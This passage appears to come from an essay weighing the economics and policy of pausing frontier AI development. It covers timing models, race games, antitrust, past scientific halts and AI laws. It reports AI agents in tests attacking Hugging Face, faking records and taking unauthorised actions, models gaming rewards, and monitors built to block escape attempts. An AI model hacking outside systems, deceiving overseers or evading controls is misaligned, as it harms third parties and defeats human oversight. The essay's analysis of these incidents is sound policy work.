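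In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for not supporting the 2023 pause. If they are right about when safety work goes fastest, a long pause now would use up public patience that governments may need later.

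The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this kind of case for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people Bostrom wants to help, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Their disagreement is partly about the size of the risk and how quickly safety work can reduce it, both of which are inputs to the model.

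In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. In the paper, Bostrom does consider concern for children, which favours waiting, but points out that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This answers the point about children better than the one about the world ending, because love for one's parents doesn't offset the wish for humanity to survive.

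Another reply is that AI might deliver much of the medical benefit without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer delay, perhaps of 50 years. A pause that allowed specialised medical AI to continue could therefore save many of the lives in his calculation, although nobody knows how much such systems could achieve on their own.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a few percent risk of catastrophe, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. An ageing executive with no interest in later generations might therefore choose a much riskier launch date than the public would.

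### How much to spend on safety

A government can also pay for safety research to try to reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year to remove it. In his fuller model, most of the cases he tried justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

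One per cent of US GDP is roughly $330 billion. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today. They estimate that spending $400 billion well over a decade would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In the US alone, that would save about 340,000 lives on average, at less than $1.2 million each. US agencies routinely pay more than that to save a life.

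But money may not reduce the risk by that much. Jones says his result depends on how effective the spending is, and nobody has shown how many billions it takes to make AI 1% less likely to cause a disaster. If extra researchers and computing power can solve alignment quickly, governments may be able to buy safety without slowing AI. If each experiment has to build on the last, more spending can't substitute for the time a pause would provide.

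### Whether faster growth could reduce the danger

All the calculations so far assume that slower development is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster development may often be safer. Humanity lives with dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and stopping progress would leave it exposed to them indefinitely. Faster progress could bring forward the vaccines, defences and wealth that make the world safer.

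In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The cumulative risk, *X*, is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years, and humanity survives with probability e^(−X). Suppose, for illustration, that the world must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that carries a risk of 0.5% a year. If that takes 40 years, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 20 years, *X* is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. If progress stops partway through, the yearly risk never goes away and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

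Speeding up only helps if later technology is safer, and the basic model gives no reason to expect that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a reason in how people's priorities change with wealth. As in Jones's model, richer people value their lives more and extra consumption less, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as a society gets richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have also found it in models of pollution.

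This is a much better argument for economic growth in general than for racing to build more powerful AI, because it applies to speeding up all technologies together, including the protective ones. If AI capabilities grow faster but the methods for controlling them don't, the risk can increase. A reader of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made the similar point that safe AI may be harder to build than unsafe AI, so slower growth would leave more time to make AI safe.

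The argument also works less well when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as when an AI escapes during training. In the simplest case, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so going faster doesn't change the overall risk, and stopping altogether is safest. Going faster could also make each experiment more dangerous, which would favour slowing down. Loss of control during recursive self-improvement seems much closer to this kind of danger than to the nuclear case.

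Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner, but it can make the world more dangerous if government policy is bad enough. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and could easily be high.

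Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stops for 12 months while the supply of computing power keeps growing. When the company resumes, the extra computing power lets it move through the later stages faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. In the main scenario, a pause at the very start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk during the wait but removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases total risk because the company holds a more dangerous model while it waits.

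That favours an early pause, while Bostrom favours a late one. They disagree because Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from studying a nearly finished system, while the saving in the other model comes from catching up quickly after the pause. But that catch-up could easily add risk if the danger of each step rises more than in proportion to its speed. Bostrom lists such a burst of rapid progress among the ways a pause could backfire. A government that imposed an early pause could reduce this danger by limiting how fast companies resume development.

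### Acting now or waiting to learn more

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and the public depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Governments that regulate AI early may therefore target the wrong danger, for example by limiting pre-training compute when most progress comes from elsewhere. If they wait, they would have to overcome resistance from companies with trillions of dollars at stake and customers who had reorganised their work around AI.

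Collingridge's dilemma does not by itself favour early or late regulation, but the risk of irreversible harm gives people a reason to hold back until they know more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this for a new technology that spreads across the economy. In the model, the technology makes production grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries will be unable to give it up.

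An industry should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain in output is greater than μ × λ × η × L. μ (mu) is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ (lambda) is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and η (eta) is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. L is what society loses if the industry is stuck, including both the continuing damage and the output the industry could have produced with the old technology. If η were zero, there would be no reason to wait, because every industry could switch back after the disaster.

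Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so μ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman initially set μ at 20%, λ at 5% a year and η at 50%. By their formula, μ would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. In their model, the least dangerous industries should adopt the technology first and the riskiest last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

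If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, a short delay removes only a small part of the long-run benefit. This is a useful reply to the argument that AI is too valuable to slow down, because if its dangers grow along with its abilities, great promise can be a reason for more caution.

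In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the industries where it could do the most harm while leaving other industries free to use it. Both policies restrict the use of AI, so the model supports a moratorium like Bachelet's more directly than a halt to training.

The 40 years should not be taken literally, because the model assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, however little they use the technology. In reality, much of what we know about misbehaving AI agents comes from running them. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that early use could speed up learning or increase the risk, and suggest that trying the technology in a few industries might be worthwhile. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

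Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient who dies before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it. Regulation can be hard to undo as well, and Bostrom warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that prevent irreversible mistakes and are easy to change, such as a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

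A government can also pause AI development without setting an end date in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it again each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20%. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the model, this gives better results than any fixed delay. This supports pauses that end when a condition is met, but such pauses require tests that models can't cheat on and a decision-maker who will accept a bad result.

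### Inputs that economists have to guess

The biggest weakness in all these models is the probability of catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman took their 20% from a survey in which AI experts gave a median existential risk of about 10%, then doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. However precise the mathematics, that number is no more reliable than the survey answers behind it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even a low probability justifies substantial investment in safety, so people can accept its conclusion with less agreement about the exact risk. The case for a pause depends more on the probability because a pause costs more than research.

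Economists know even less about how much a pause would reduce the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is zero if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%. Waiting isn't worthwhile if safety work progresses very slowly, and a short delay is enough to remove most of the risk if it progresses very quickly. Nobody has measured this rate for current AI systems, and it would probably change during a pause, depending on whether companies put their staff and computing power into safety work or simply waited.

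Together, these two unknowns can determine whether a pause is worthwhile. If the risk is 20% and a year's pause removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, slightly less than needed to justify the pause in the original example. If the pause removes half of the risk, the reduction is 10 points, more than four times what is needed.

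## Whether companies can hold back without a government

A pause can do society more good than harm and still leave the company that pauses worse off. That company loses sales and perhaps staff to its rivals, while everyone shares the safety benefits. Governments have less need to act if customers, investors, employees or agreements between companies can offset that disadvantage.

### The race as a game

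The table illustrates the companies' prisoner's dilemma with hypothetical payoffs. Companies A and B each choose whether to pace or race. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing earns A an extra point whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race. Each gets 2, but would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

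A penalty can reverse this. Let P be the expected penalty for racing, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Racing is then worth 4 − P against a company that paces and 2 − P against one that races, so pacing is better in both cases if P is above 1. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the penalty has to be more than 4. The penalty doesn't have to come from a government. Lost customers, lawsuits or the resignation of key researchers would work just as well if they were damaging and likely enough.

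Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly may also deter each other from racing. Suppose both pace until one races, after which both race for good. The company that races first gains one point once, then loses one point in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction *d* as much as the round before, those losses add up to *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is more than one half. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and has time to respond. The leading companies fear that whoever automates AI research first might get so far ahead that no response would matter.

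The payoffs are also open to dispute. An executive who thought racing alone would probably end in disaster might value it at 2 rather than 4. Pacing would then be the best choice if the rival also paced, so the companies would need proof of each other's restraint more than penalties.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more detailed race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by giving up safety, which runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would give up enough safety to overtake it. Enmity is 1 if a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and lower if it considers the victory less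 bad. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is 60%.

Armstrong and his co-authors found in a model that adding more teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that letting the teams learn more about each other's capabilities can too. The second finding weakens the case for having companies publish how fast they are progressing. The model leaves out whether rivals can see how careful each of them is, so the finding doesn't count against sharing that information.

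### Whether customers reward safety

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026 that the market already gives companies a strong incentive to align their models, because people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported that Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to do the same. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that companies should pause when they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to the companies racing to develop AI, so it would lose money if they slowed down.

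The argument is fairly convincing when the buyer suffers the harm. An agent that spends its user's money on the wrong things or leaks their passwords will not keep many users, so Meta had good commercial reasons to delay one that was not ready. Ordinary software companies fix faults for the same reason, mostly without a regulator telling them to.

The argument from customer demand is much less convincing when the harm falls on someone else. Agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer, and the agents were not a product that anyone could stop buying. A model can also harm other people by doing what its user asks. Someone who wants to commit fraud will pay more for an agent that obeys them, so customer demand can reward harmful behaviour.

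Customers cannot do much about rare disasters either, because nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether its developer is running a 1% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Companies also cannot lose more than they own. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. They would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth $100 billion to society.

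Liability law reduces the problem by making companies pay for harm to outsiders, but it has the same limit. Amodei wants both liability and regulation because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

Amodei calls his version of the market argument the "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to copy it. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

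Researchers with rare skills can probably put more pressure on a company than ordinary customers can, and they know more about how the company works. But the only evidence that this pressure has an effect is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suggests that some candidates may praise a practice just to show Anthropic that they would fit in. The strategy also works best for the leading company, so Anthropic has to take part in the race it wants to improve, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

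### Anthropic's promise to stop

The 2023 letter asked companies to stop but attached no penalty or reward, and there is no record that any did. Six months later, Aguirre complained through the Future of Life Institute that companies acknowledged a pause might be needed but would not say when or how it might happen.

That same month, Anthropic did say when it would stop, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

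The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. By Anthropic's own account, the cost of these safeguards was reasonable, and none required it to stop while other companies continued.

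Anthropic replaced the commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason: if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

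Another reason, besides competition, was that Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security services. A law with the same thresholds would have had the same testing problem, although a government could have helped with security.

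Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can already make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. When only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match that safeguard but will not necessarily delay.

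This is conditional restraint, much like pacing for as long as the other company does, but the conditions are demanding. One secretive competitor could release Anthropic from its promise to match its rivals, because nobody outside that competitor would have strong evidence about its safety.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders considered the revision a broken commitment. The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends Anthropic by pointing out that it had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly answers the charge of dishonesty, but it also means that rivals and the public could never have relied on the promise. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. Its board can approve such changes after consulting a trust that helps govern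 the company, without asking anyone who depends on the policy.

Anthropic says it had not yet faced the choice of pausing alone when it gave up the promise, so the promise was never tested.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training a few months later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, ABC News reported in August in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One cause was the unauthorised action by Mythos 5 during an AISI test, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic had previously said that it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed, Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized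 actions*. When OpenAI paused again in September, it said it expected to need more pauses, Condon reported.

In the simplest version of the race game, neither company would have stopped. The most likely explanation is that the incidents changed the payoffs. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack during training could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Stopping also didn't put either company far behind, because its main rival stopped at about the same time.

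The companies used the time to add some controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

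Anthropic went further in November by slowing down without being prompted by an incident. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress was too slow, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research.

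Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The step is indeed small, since a company that finished such a model every three months would keep its newest model out of that research for only about 15% of the time.

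The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, and Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a year that included six weeks without progress would still bring about 77% more progress than a full year at the old speed.

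Outsiders also can't easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The worry has a precedent from April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and nobody counted that as a pause.

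Embedded evaluators could settle questions like this because they could see what a company's chips were doing. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to doing so. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also limit their access or send them away.

Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. ABC News gave no reason for the rise, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but the price would probably have fallen if shareholders severely punished every delay.

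The case against stopping alone is stronger when a company believes it is more careful than its rivals. RogerDearnaley, another participant in the same discussion, gave an example in which Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by dropping out. The logic is sound, but every company can apply it to itself, and they cannot all be the most careful. So a company's confidence in its own caution is a poor reason to let it decide when to continue.

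### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of protection. A company would monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an independent outsider would check it again, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed.

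The signatories thus accepted outside scrutiny, though only voluntarily. Zuckerberg and Huang had thought the market made outside scrutiny unnecessary. But the signatories did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI, so a company could follow the accord in full and keep racing. The accord also includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

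Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the hard part is getting executives to act on warnings. The committee of directors could help, but directors also answer to shareholders who want the company to beat its competitors.

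### Agreeing on a limit

An agreement to pace AI development needs a way to detect violations. In November, when Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, they suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to improve steadily as developers use more computing power in pre-training, so it could show a gradual approach to a limit.

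Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a strange way to compare AI with people. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, humans were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models, which could do very little else that people can do. Perplexity can help rank models, but setting a limit would require a separate judgement about which score is dangerous.

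Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic. He offered to collaborate and released Anthropic's figures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

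That last objection is especially serious because both companies had pointed to their reinforcement learning as a source of the summer's attacks. Models trained this way can learn to earn rewards in ways their developers never intended. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage more reinforcement learning while slowing the part of training that causes less trouble.

Kaplan's reply is also mildly encouraging, because within a week of the proposal two fierce competitors were publicly discussing how to measure a shared limit, and one disclosed its own numbers to do so. OpenAI had already said it would work with other frontier companies with or without government support, according to ABC News. Even if the companies agreed on a measure, they would still have to decide where to set the limit and what to do if a company exceeded it.

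### The antitrust problem

The law may make such an agreement risky. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks much like an agreement to limit supply. Anyone who wins a private lawsuit over such a deal can recover three times their losses. The law could therefore reduce the payoff of 3 for two companies that agree to pace, when the aim is to reduce the payoff for racing.

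In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements alone seem a fairly weak basis, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement. Companies may act alike as long as each decides for itself, and they may jointly ask the government for regulation. Anthropic did not need a rival's consent for its six-week delay, so that kind of step carries little antitrust risk.

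A private agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI would be harder to defend, even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that competitors cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public.

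Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman disagreed that they needed to wait for one. Both have a point, because sharing alignment research or agreeing on testing methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release models. The White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, which probably carry the lower risk, but customers can still sue over an agreement that a president has signed.

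Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Companies allowed to coordinate on safety could use the exemption to protect their lead or keep prices high, much as Mistral and the French finance minister suspected. If a regulator limits the pace of AI development, the companies don't need to agree among themselves, so antitrust law is a better argument for regulation than for letting the industry organise its own slowdown.

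### Earlier halts in science

Scientists have stopped dangerous or controversial work several times, with and without help from governments.

| Halt | Who enforced it | How long it held | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Scientists, through peer pressure | About seven months, until safety rules replaced it | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |
| US funding for risky virus research, 2014–17 | The US government, by withholding grants | Just over three years, until case-by-case review replaced it | Nobody officially, though critics dispute some work in Wuhan |
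| Editing human embryos for birth, from 2015 | Scientific opinion, and laws in many countries | Just under three years until the first known breach; most scientists still observe it | He Jiankui, in China |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from cancer viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

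The halt was short and had a clear end, and scientists who observed it lost little more than a few months of publications. Competition soon made compliance harder. Several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that its attempt had used material the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work by the rules.

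Virus researchers also began with a voluntary halt. In January 2012, after two teams had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets, leading flu scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days but waited a year. The US government began its own pause in October 2014 after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. According to the NIH, it stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

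The government could enforce the pause easily because it was paying for the research, but privately funded laboratories and those abroad were free to continue. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus research it supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics have argued ever since that it should have. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants.

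The norm against editing embryos for birth depended more on reputation. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public, which is a reason to doubt that an employee would always expose a fake pause at an AI company.

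Still, one breach did not destroy the norm. Other scientists condemned the experiment instead of rushing to copy it, and a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the procedure, five of them with exceptions. But clinics lost little business by holding back, because parents could already avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos, whereas an AI company that holds back may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

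In a 2008 *Nature* article about Asilomar, Berg noted that in the 1970s most scientists in the field worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now work for companies that put commercial considerations first. His colleagues also agreed to their halt early, two years before the founding of Genentech, the first company to make a business of recombinant DNA. Anthropic, by contrast, had just raised $81 billion from new shareholders when it delayed its next model.

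## What laws and government orders have done so far

Several governments already regulate frontier AI companies, which gives some evidence of what regulation can do. Their laws mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI. The most forceful action so far was a US Commerce Department order to a single company.

### The laws on frontier developers

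California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

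Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

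New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

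The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. All these developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

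Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Under the AI Act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. EU lawmakers have postponed most of the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later. They did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

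Two state legislatures have voted to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, even during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in its first version of the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it.

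### What the laws have changed

SB 53 aims partly to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to choose and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The paper also credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

SB 53's effect on companies is harder to see, because many had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The law adds the power to punish a company for ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

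A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to publish and explain a significant change within 30 days, but doesn't stop it from lowering its own standards. For this reason, a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

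Little public evidence exists yet on whether companies report incidents as they should. California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. In Europe, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the act covers may be part of the reason. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that causes none of these may not count.

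California's definition has a similar gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state's law mostly requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it may have depended on whether the agents' faked records counted as that kind of deception. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

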